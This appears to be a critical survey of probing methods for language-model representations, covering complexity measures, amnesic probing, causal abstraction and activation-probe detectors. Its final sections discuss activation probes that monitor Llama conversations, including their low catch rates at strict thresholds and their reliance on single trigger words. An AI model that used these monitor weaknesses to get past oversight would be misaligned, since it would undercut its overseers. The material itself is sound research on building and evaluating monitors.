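A detail of the experiment may exaggerate the effect. The one-hot vectors passed through a table of word vectors that was trained with the probe, while BERT's vectors stayed fixed. The penalty in the paper's formula covers only *W*, so training could make the word vectors longer and *W* smaller without changing any prediction.

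The frontiers for the memorisation measure were nearly flat, because perceptrons that memorised little tagged about as well as those that memorised a lot. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that these tasks are too easy to show what BERT adds, and called for full dependency parsing as a probing task.

### A parser with its context layer removed

For this they took a well-known parser that Dozat and Manning published in 2017. Normally, its word vectors first go through a recurrent network, which lets each word's vector absorb information from the rest of the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues removed that network. What remains is two perceptrons and a table of weights *W*:

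$$\ell_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{head}}(h_i)^\top\, W\, \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{tail}}(h_j)$$

Here ℓ<sub>ij</sub> is the score for word *i* as the head of word *j*, and a softmax over *i* turns the scores into probabilities. The scoring is biaffine, which is close to Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe. Each perceptron processes one word at a time, so any information the parser uses about a word's context has to come from the word's vector.

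Accuracy here is the share of words with the right head. To measure complexity, the researchers shuffled the heads within each sentence and tested how well the parser memorised them. The hypervolumes were:

| Language | BERT | fastText | Random vector per word | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| English | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Finnish | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
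| Marathi | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Turkish | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

In English, BERT leads fastText by 0.17 on parsing, compared with 0.04 on part-of-speech tags under the same measure. Marathi is an exception that the paper doesn't explain. There, BERT is slightly behind fastText even on parsing, the harder task, and further behind on tags (0.50 against 0.57). Multilingual BERT may be weak in Marathi.

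The parsing result doesn't establish that BERT encodes much more syntax than fastText, because any representation that includes position and context would have an advantage. Without its recurrent network, the parser gets no information from fastText vectors about where a word stands in the sentence. An untrained copy of BERT would have been the natural baseline, but the comparison doesn't include one.

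Still, the experiment weakens the case for keeping probing apart from parsing. The probe has a parser's task, scoring function and usual accuracy measure, and the researchers did not shrink it to a fixed size. It differs from an ordinary parser only in that it lacks the component that would build up context on its own, and that the researchers report the whole curve of accuracy against complexity instead of just the best point. On this account, a probe needs restrictions on where its information comes from and an honest report of its capacity, but not a special task or loss. The perceptron parser of the same year had led to a similar conclusion.

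### Choosing the probe and the representation together

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, go further and reject any distinction between probing tasks and other tasks. They think the useful question for both is how much a representation helps a learner generalise on the task, and they answer it by looking for the best pair of representation and probe.

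Their measure is the Bayesian evidence. For a type of probe *P* with a prior over its weights θ, it is

$$p(y \mid h, P) = \int p(y \mid h, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid P)\, d\theta$$

which is the probability of the correct labels, averaged over all the weights the prior allows, before any training.

This average penalises complexity automatically. Suppose four words each need one of two tags, so there are 16 possible labellings. A rigid probe that can produce only two of them, with equal probability, gives each a probability of 1/2. A flexible probe that can produce all 16 with equal probability gives each 1/16. If the true labelling is one of the rigid probe's two, the rigid probe has the higher evidence. Otherwise, its evidence is zero and the flexible probe's is higher. When both probes can produce the true labelling, −log<sub>2</sub> of the evidence is 1 bit for the rigid probe and 4 bits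 for the flexible one. These are code lengths, which is why Immer and colleagues call description length equivalent to evidence.

For each representation, they computed the evidence for linear probes and for perceptrons with one or two hidden layers, using different weight decays, and kept the highest evidence. Two representations may therefore end up with different probes. The tasks covered individual words and pairs of linked words in six languages, and whole sentences in English.

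On the word and pair tasks, a linear probe was seldom the best choice, except for vectors of pure noise, where nothing beats always predicting the most common label. A linear probe could also be too complex, which counts against treating "linear" as a synonym for "simple". On German part-of-speech tags with BERT, linear probes overfitted when weight decay was weak. When each weight had its own penalty, training on English tags pushed a large group of weights to zero.

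BERT had higher evidence than fastText for dependency labels in every language. FastText had higher evidence for tense, and for all the word-level tasks in Turkish. Immer and colleagues attribute the Turkish result to the language's grammar, which strings suffixes together, and to how fastText builds a word's vector from pieces of its spelling.

Immer and colleagues also report that random vectors never beat trained ones, and present this as a solution to an old problem in probing. But their random vectors were either noise or an arbitrary identifier for each word. The results that raised the problem mostly came from untrained networks, whose vectors preserve a good deal of information about the sentence. Immer and colleagues did not test those.

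### Deriving the family from a symmetry

All of these methods start from a collection of probes that the researcher assembled. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, try to derive the collection instead. Their argument runs:

1. Take two language models that give identical scores to every possible next word on every input. A property that one model has, the other should have too.
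2. Both models compute those scores from their final vectors by a linear step. Under mild conditions, the two sets of final vectors can then differ only by an invertible affine map, *h′* = *Ah* + *b*, which stretches, rotates and shifts the space.
3. The choice between *h* and *h′* is therefore arbitrary. If the family contains a probe that reads a property from *h*, it should also contain one that reads it from *h′*.
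4. A probe should be shallow. Lee and Kondor take this to mean that the family consists of all weighted sums of a finite set of functions.
5. The only families that satisfy both demands, apart from the trivial one, are the polynomials up to some fixed degree.

Linear probes are the case of degree one. At degree two, a probe may also use squares and products of pairs of coordinates.

A single coordinate shows why other functions fail. Shifting *x*² by *t* gives *x*² − 2*tx* + *t*², which is still a weighted sum of *x*², *x* and 1. But perceptrons use a kinked function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each shift moves the kink to a new place, and no finite set of these kinked functions can produce all the others by weighted sums.

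This improves on choosing linear probes out of habit, but the theorem excludes less than it seems to. A perceptron with ten hidden units can absorb any affine change of coordinates into its first layer, so it meets the symmetry requirement. It fails only the requirement of closure under addition, because the sum of two such perceptrons may need twenty hidden units. Lee and Kondor's definition of shallow therefore excludes it, although most people would consider it a small probe. The low-rank quadratic probes that Lee and Kondor recommend aren't closed under addition either; they are subsets of an admissible family.

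The symmetry is also exact only at the final layer, as Lee and Kondor acknowledge, while probes for syntax tend to do best in the middle layers.

Their main test on real text used subject–verb agreement in three small Pythia models. They trained linear probes for 30 properties, applied them to a subject and a verb, and trained another probe on the resulting 60 scores to predict whether the two words agree in number. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, a linear probe scored 0.755 for the largest model and a low-rank quadratic probe scored 0.955. An unrestricted quadratic probe scored 0.872 because it overfitted.

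Subject-verb agreement suits a quadratic probe because it depends on the product of two features: whether the subject is singular or plural, and whether the verb is. But the subject and verb in each pair came from different sentences. Pythia never processed them together, so neither vector could have encoded whether they agree. The quadratic probe computed agreement itself from the two separate features, even though its probe family passes the invariance test.

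### Does every measure rest on an arbitrary choice?

The usual objection to measuring complexity is that the measure still depends on the researcher's preferences. Pimentel and colleagues raise this objection against description length, arguing that someone can always "hack" the prior so that the probes they like count as simple. They say this is why they added the memorisation measure, which needs no prior.

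The objection applies equally to the other methods. The online code depends on the agreed architecture and training procedure. The nuclear norm has no upper limit, so Pimentel and colleagues had to pick a cutoff before they could compute an area. The norm also depends on scale. If every vector is ten times longer, a probe can make the same predictions with weights one-tenth as large, so it appears ten times simpler. Immer and colleagues write that their method, unlike the Pareto hypervolume, doesn't depend on a choice of complexity metric, but the evidence depends on the priors over weights and on which architectures they include. Lee and Kondor replace these choices with two others, a symmetry and a definition of shallowness.

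Changing the measure shows how much this matters. The table gives the hypervolumes for part-of-speech tagging, with BERT first and fastText second.

| Language | Nuclear norm | Rank | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.70 |
| English | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.79 / 0.75 |
| Finnish | 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Marathi | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.50 / 0.57 |
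| Turkish | 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.76 | 0.67 / 0.69 |

BERT leads on every measure in English, as fastText does in Turkish. In Basque, Finnish and Marathi, which one leads depends on the measure. On dependency labels, where context matters more, BERT leads or ties on every measure in all five languages. So the objection is decisive when the difference is small but matters little when it is large, and researchers can tell which case they have by reporting more than one measure.

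The objection doesn't favour returning to a fixed cap either, because allowing only linear probes is also a prior, one that gives every other function a probability of zero. Pimentel and colleagues themselves call measuring a probe's complexity "a very open problem".

### Doing without a trained probe

If training the probe causes the trouble, one could test the vectors without training. Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Is Probing All You Need?*, recommend what they call indicator tasks, which query the vectors directly, usually by measuring how similar they are to each other. Because these tasks have no training set, there is no data for a probe to memorise and no probe complexity to measure.

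They tested the idea on BERT after using RLACE to erase gender bias from the vectors of words that have no explicit gender, such as "captain" or "lipstick". RLACE erases a property by removing the directions that a linear classifier could use. A linear probe's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 99.95 to 48.7 per cent, which is chance, but the indicators barely changed. One of them, the correlation between a word's original bias and the share of biased words among its 100 nearest neighbours, fell only from 0.638 to 0.601.

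Levy and colleagues conclude that indicators give a more accurate picture. The indicators did detect something the linear probe missed, but that probe was bound to fail because RLACE was designed to defeat linear classifiers. A perceptron might also have found the remaining bias, but Levy and colleagues didn't try one.

Their other experiment compared two ways of erasing grammatical features such as tense and number. Projecting the vectors again after each feature scored better with probes, while projecting them only once, at the end, scored better with the indicator. The indicator takes four words, such as "walked, hiked, strolling, bumped", and picks the one least similar to the rest. Here "strolling" is the odd one out in grammar and "bumped" in meaning. In English, the indicator picked the grammatical outlier 9.4 per cent of the time with the original vectors, 20.2 per cent after repeated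 projection and 3.6 per cent after the single projection.

After repeated projection, the outlier in grammar was picked more often, rising to 20.2 per cent, while the rate for the outlier in meaning fell from 77.5 to 41.1 per cent. Levy and colleagues take the rise as a sign that repeated projection made grammar more prominent, but both rates moved towards the 25 per cent expected from random picking. General damage to the vectors would also have this effect, and in that case the probes' result, that repeated projection removed more of the grammar, could still be correct.

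Indicators also require choosing word lists and a similarity measure. The usual measure, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, changes when the space is stretched, so an indicator can give different scores for two models that Lee and Kondor would count as equivalent. Levy and colleagues admit that there is no simple method for designing an indicator, and that an indicator's absolute score is as hard to interpret as a probe's. They recommend reporting indicators alongside probes, and reserving linear probes for testing whether a linear separation exists.

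## Does the right design depend on what the probe is for?

The arguments so far concern probes that describe what a representation encodes, but probes used for other purposes have to meet different requirements. A researcher may want to know whether the examined model uses the encoded information to produce its output, and an engineer may just want a detector that takes little compute and works on new data.

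### Encoded but not needed

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks encode properties their task doesn't require. They trained networks on natural language inference, the task of classifying whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Tense can matter in this task, since "She is leaving" doesn't imply "She left".

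To make tense useless, they kept only the training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, 69,652 out of 392,702. They trained other networks of the same design on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. They then froze all the networks and trained perceptron probes on the sentence vectors to tell past from present. The verbs in the probes' test sentences did not appear in their training sentences, so memorising verbs did not help.

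In one of the designs, probes identified the tense 82.8 per cent of the time when the network had trained only on the past tense and 82.9 per cent when it had trained on mixed tenses, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The results were similar when probes identified whether the subject or object was singular or plural.

Much of this information came from the pre-trained word vectors that the networks started with. When these were replaced with random vectors, accuracy on tense fell to about 63 per cent, again with hardly any difference between the two kinds of training. If a property never varies in the training data, training does not favour either encoding or discarding it.

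Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings of the letters *a* and *b* began with the same letter. They inserted a *c* at a random position in half of the strings. The *c* had nothing to do with the answer, but every probe they tried could detect it from the network's vectors well above chance. The probes ranged in size from 10 hidden units to two layers of 1,000.

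A simpler probe therefore doesn't solve this problem. The probe correctly detects that the information is there, but this doesn't show that the network relies on it. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one, because a network can't use information it doesn't have. But a linear probe can miss information that later layers use. Ruling out use therefore takes a probe at least as capable as those layers, contrary to the usual advice to keep probes weak.

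### Removing a property

A more direct test is to remove the property and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, do this as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier uses from every vector.
3. Repeat both steps on the altered vectors until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label, to within one percentage point.
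4. Pass the altered vectors through the rest of the examined model and compare its output with the original.

For a single direction *w* of length one, the removal is

$$h' = h - (w^\top h)\,w$$

For example, if the classifier uses only the first of three numbers, the vector (3, 1, 2) becomes (0, 1, 2). Repeating this removal is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

Elazar and colleagues applied it to the last layer of BERT and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In the main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so BERT was right 94 per cent of the time before they removed any directions. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

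| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
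| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A linear probe could find the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, yet removing this information did not hurt performance. Coarse part-of-speech tags were only slightly easier to find, but removing them lowered performance by 32 points. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the drop in performance after removal, though six properties are too few to establish much.

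The result for phrases depends on the task. When BERT had to guess a hidden word, removing information about where phrases end lowered its accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, while random removal lowered it only to 57.3, so BERT may make slight use of phrase boundaries when it has to guess. Elazar and colleagues also found that removing this information from some middle layers lowered accuracy more. A property that is useless at the last layer may therefore have been useful earlier.

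The figures for dependency labels are hard to interpret because INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors. Removing that many would degrade almost any information, and removing dimensions at random did nearly as much damage.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average vector of words with that label and the average vector of all other words. LEACE removes about as many directions and provably leaves no linear information about the property. Each table cell gives word-prediction accuracy after removing the property, then after removing the same number of random directions.

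| Method | Dependency labels | Fine tags | Coarse tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so INLP provided no evidence that BERT used those two. With the other methods, targeted removal always did more damage than random removal, which suggests that BERT uses all three. But most of the 87-point loss for dependency labels in the original study came from removing other information along with the labels, since the loss was 15 points with mean projection and 7 with LEACE.

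Random directions are a weak control for these methods because a random direction in a 768-dimensional space usually carries little of the variation between words, while mean projection picks directions along which words differ. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how much information was lost rather than which information. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues partly address this by giving the model the correct labels back and retraining its output step, which brought accuracy to about 97 per cent.

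Probe design matters for amnesic probing too, because the method removes only what its classifiers can detect. When Elazar and colleagues linearly removed coarse part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the later layers could still recover them, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. The later layers may have reconstructed the tags from other words, or from traces that no linear classifier could detect. This matters less at the last layer, because Elazar and colleagues treat the next step as a single matrix. A linear probe matches that step, as the architectural bottleneck principle recommends.

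### Can any network be matched to any algorithm?

Removing a property can show that a model needs it, but not what the model does with it. Causal abstraction goes further by testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. For example, a language model should complete "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". One algorithm for this uses a single internal variable to record whether the first or second person named is the giver, then outputs the other person's name.

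To test this, a researcher runs the model on another sentence, in which the first person named is the giver, and transfers the variable's value to the sentence about the mango. The algorithm would now answer "Kristi". If the network works the same way, transferring the matching part of its vector should make it answer "Kristi" too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

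The difficulty is in finding the matching part. Researchers train an alignment map φ, a reversible function that rewrites the vector in new coordinates. They apply φ to both vectors, copy some of the coordinates from one to the other, and convert the result back:

$$h' = \varphi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{swap}(\varphi(h_1),\, \varphi(h_2))\big)$$

The map usually consists of a rotation or reflection, which makes it linear, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when φ can be any reversible function. They prove that a perfect map between a network and any algorithm for its task then always exists, given five assumptions:

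- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same vector.
- In every layer, there is at least one vector that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The proof covers swaps between vectors that real inputs produce. Roughly, the map can recover the inputs from their vectors, because the vectors lose no information. It can then arrange the new coordinates so that each swap ends at a vector for which the network gives the algorithm's answer. Such a map itself contains all the knowledge of the algorithm, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. Researchers have long had the same worry about powerful probes.

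A perfect map might exist but be impossible to train, so they also ran experiments. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the sentences with two names, and only those with 160 million or more learned to complete them. But with a non-linear map, the interchange intervention accuracy was 100 per cent for models of every size before any training. These models can't solve the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves it.

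They also tested small perceptrons on a task with four inputs, in which the network decides whether the two pairs of inputs are both equal or both unequal, as opposed to one of each. A non-linear map reached over 80 per cent on an untrained network. On trained networks, the algorithm's variables appeared much easier to find in the first layers than in the third when linear maps were used. With non-linear maps, that difference disappeared, so a researcher's account of where the computation happens would depend on the choice of map.

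Even the non-linear map failed on one algorithm, which copies the first input and does everything else in a single step. Accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent, and Sutter and colleagues think their map was too small for this algorithm. In practice, a powerful map can't match every algorithm to every network, although the untrained models show that it can match far too many.

The theorem doesn't apply if φ is restricted to linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of a linear map rose as the model improved during training, while an eight-layer map was near-perfect throughout. Sutter and colleagues admit that this makes the linear map look more trustworthy, but they can't give a formal reason to prefer it. The linear map also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did.

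*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) provides some practical support for linear maps. It reports no known case of a pre-trained large language model storing a variable non-linearly and using it in that form, although small networks do. However, *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can link unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable the researcher is looking for. In its experiments, more expressive maps could make a subject's gender appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper still recommends trying such maps when simple ones fail, on tasks hard enough to expose a false match.

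A better safeguard may be to test the map on new data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their non-linear maps no longer worked. This suggests that the maps had memorised facts about particular names, much as Hewitt and Liang's perceptrons memorised words. A linear map that failed the same test would be no more trustworthy than these non-linear ones.

Intervening on a model is still better evidence that it uses information than a probe's accuracy is. But it doesn't end the argument about complexity, because researchers have to decide which classifiers to allow when identifying the information to remove, or which functions to allow as alignment maps. Sutter and colleagues draw this parallel with the debate about probes, which they say was never resolved.

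### Detecting high-stakes conversations

An engineer who wants a detector can ignore much of this. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag conversations in which a language model's answer could have serious consequences, such as when someone asks for medical or investment advice. The probes read layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B.

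The model computes a vector for every token (a word or part of a word), while the detector needs one score for the whole conversation. McKenzie and colleagues compared six designs, which differ mainly in how they combine the tokens. Three of them take the average score, the highest score, or the score of the last token. Another takes the highest average over any stretch of consecutive tokens. The softmax probe takes an average that gives more weight to high-scoring tokens, and the attention probe learns the weights separately:

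$$f = \sum_t \alpha_t\, \theta_v^\top h_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(\theta_q^\top h_t)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\theta_q^\top h_{t'})}$$

θ<sub>v</sub> scores how serious each token looks, and θ<sub>q</sub> determines how much that token counts. If θ<sub>q</sub> is zero, all tokens count equally, and the result is the plain average.

GPT-4o wrote all the training conversations, while the tests used six outside datasets, including medical notes and conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers. The attention, softmax and average probes did best and performed similarly. The last-token probe did poorly, probably because the seriousness of a conversation often depends on all of it.

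McKenzie and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The best probes averaged above 0.91. They beat Gemma-3-12B and language models with about one billion parameters, whether prompted or fine-tuned to judge the conversations. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters did better than the probes.

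The probes used about a millionth of the computation of the language models they matched. This figure assumes that Llama-3.3-70B is already running to answer the user, so producing its vectors takes no extra computation. The comparison is also slightly unequal because the probe uses vectors from a 70-billion-parameter model, while a smaller monitor has to process the text itself.

AUROC also doesn't show that both kinds of monitor miss many high-stakes conversations when the threshold is set to limit false alarms. With a threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43 per cent of high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55 per cent. If 100 out of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch 43 of them and raise 99 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither kind of monitor should be used alone where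 false alarms affect users.

One proposal is to use the probe as a first filter. The probe scores every conversation, and those with scores closest to the median, where it is least certain, also go to a language model. Their final score is the average of the probe's score and the language model's. With the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as the second stage, sending it 40 per cent of the conversations gave about the same AUROC as using that model alone on all of them.

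The probe also relied on individual words. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". An engineer may be able to fix such errors with more data. Adding just 32 labelled conversations from the kind of data the probe would run on improved its performance noticeably, and adding more made it outperform the prompted 70-billion-parameter model.

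### When the questions change

A detector has to work on data that differ from its training data. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, measured how much different changes in the data affect probes. They trained probes on four language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to tell right answers to medical questions from wrong ones. Each model was given a question with an answer and asked whether the answer was correct, and the probe used the vector at the end of the question.

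The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite 500 exam questions in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's own words, clinical notes and internet slang. Linear probes trained on 400 questions in textbook style had an average AUROC of 0.775 on the other 100. Changing the style lowered this by 0.095 on average, while moving to new medical specialties lowered it by only 0.031. AUROC fell further on other sets of exam questions, by 0.12 on one and 0.21 on another, where the probes were not far above chance.

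The researchers looked for the cause of the larger drop by rewriting 100 of the new questions in the original exam's format. This made no difference, and the effects of style and specialty were too small to explain the drop. They suspect it came from how the exam's wrong answers were written. If so, the probe had partly learned what wrong answers look like in that one exam.

Mishra and colleagues also compared three probe designs across the four styles. A perceptron with 128 hidden units scored 0.037 higher on average than the main design, a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights. They call this no meaningful gain because the margins of error overlapped in 15 of 16 comparisons. But as they point out elsewhere, overlapping margins don't show that two probes are equally good, and 0.037 is more than the probe's score dropped on new specialties.

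The simplest design was a difference-of-means probe, which needs no optimiser. It averages the vectors of right and wrong answers separately, then scores a new vector by its position along the line between the two averages. Its average drop across styles was 0.075, compared with 0.095 for the trained linear probe. On clinical notes, the hardest style, its AUROC was 0.070 higher than the trained probe's. Mishra and colleagues infer that the trained probe had overfitted to textbook prose.

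The training data mattered at least as much as the design. A linear probe gained 0.061 on the three non-textbook styles when trained on the same number of questions drawn from all four styles. Changing the design didn't address the larger problem of new exams, which the researchers tested with the linear probe.

Mishra and colleagues also tested whether a probe was necessary by asking the model whether the answer was correct and measuring the probability it gave to "Yes". This did about as well as the probe on the two larger models and 0.04 to 0.05 worse on the two smaller ones. They say the probe still has the advantage of needing only a single pass through the model, before the model writes anything. That advantage is small, because almost the same pass also produces the probability of "Yes".

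A detector's scores may also have to work as probabilities, which hardly matters to someone comparing layers. The medical probes' probabilities differed from the actual share of right answers by 34 percentage points on average. A standard correction reduced the error to 13.5 points, still well above the 5 points that researchers usually accept. For one model, the best threshold for separating right from wrong answers ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style, so a threshold set on textbook questions could give very poor results on clinical notes.

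### Is a detector just a task model?

A probe that flags conversations or wrong answers is a task model, like the search engineer's part-of-speech tagger, so its builder can also add layers or retrain the model being probed. McKenzie and colleagues mention a 2025 Anthropic project that used both linear probes and partly fine-tuned copies of the model for the same kind of monitoring.

Control tasks are also much less useful for a detector. If it succeeds by memorising that "launder" is a worrying word, the engineer can accept that as long as the detector works on new conversations. Low selectivity would be a warning that it might not, but the engineer can check this directly by testing it on new conversations.

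Simplicity still has some value for ordinary engineering reasons. With few training examples, McKenzie and colleagues got the best results from the plain average, and the attention and softmax probes did better only with more data. The difference-of-means probe handled clinical notes best. These results support starting with a simple probe, but they don't support a rule against complex ones. The perceptron was slightly better on average in the medical study, and the best detectors of high-stakes conversations were whole language models. Saving compute is a stronger argument for small probes when a detector has to check every conversation, although much of the saving comes from reusing vectors the examined model has already computed. A probe with one hidden layer would still use very little compute compared with a language model.

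Researchers can easily confuse the two purposes when they interpret a working detector. Mishra and colleagues call the line that separates right answers from wrong ones a "truth direction", which is a claim about what the model represents. Their probes scored at chance when trained on shuffled labels, but this control doesn't show what pattern the probes found with the real labels. The pattern could be truth or the typical style of a wrong answer in one exam. An engineer who uses the probe only on that exam doesn't need to know which, but the sharp drop in performance on another exam is a reason to doubt that the probe had found truth in general.
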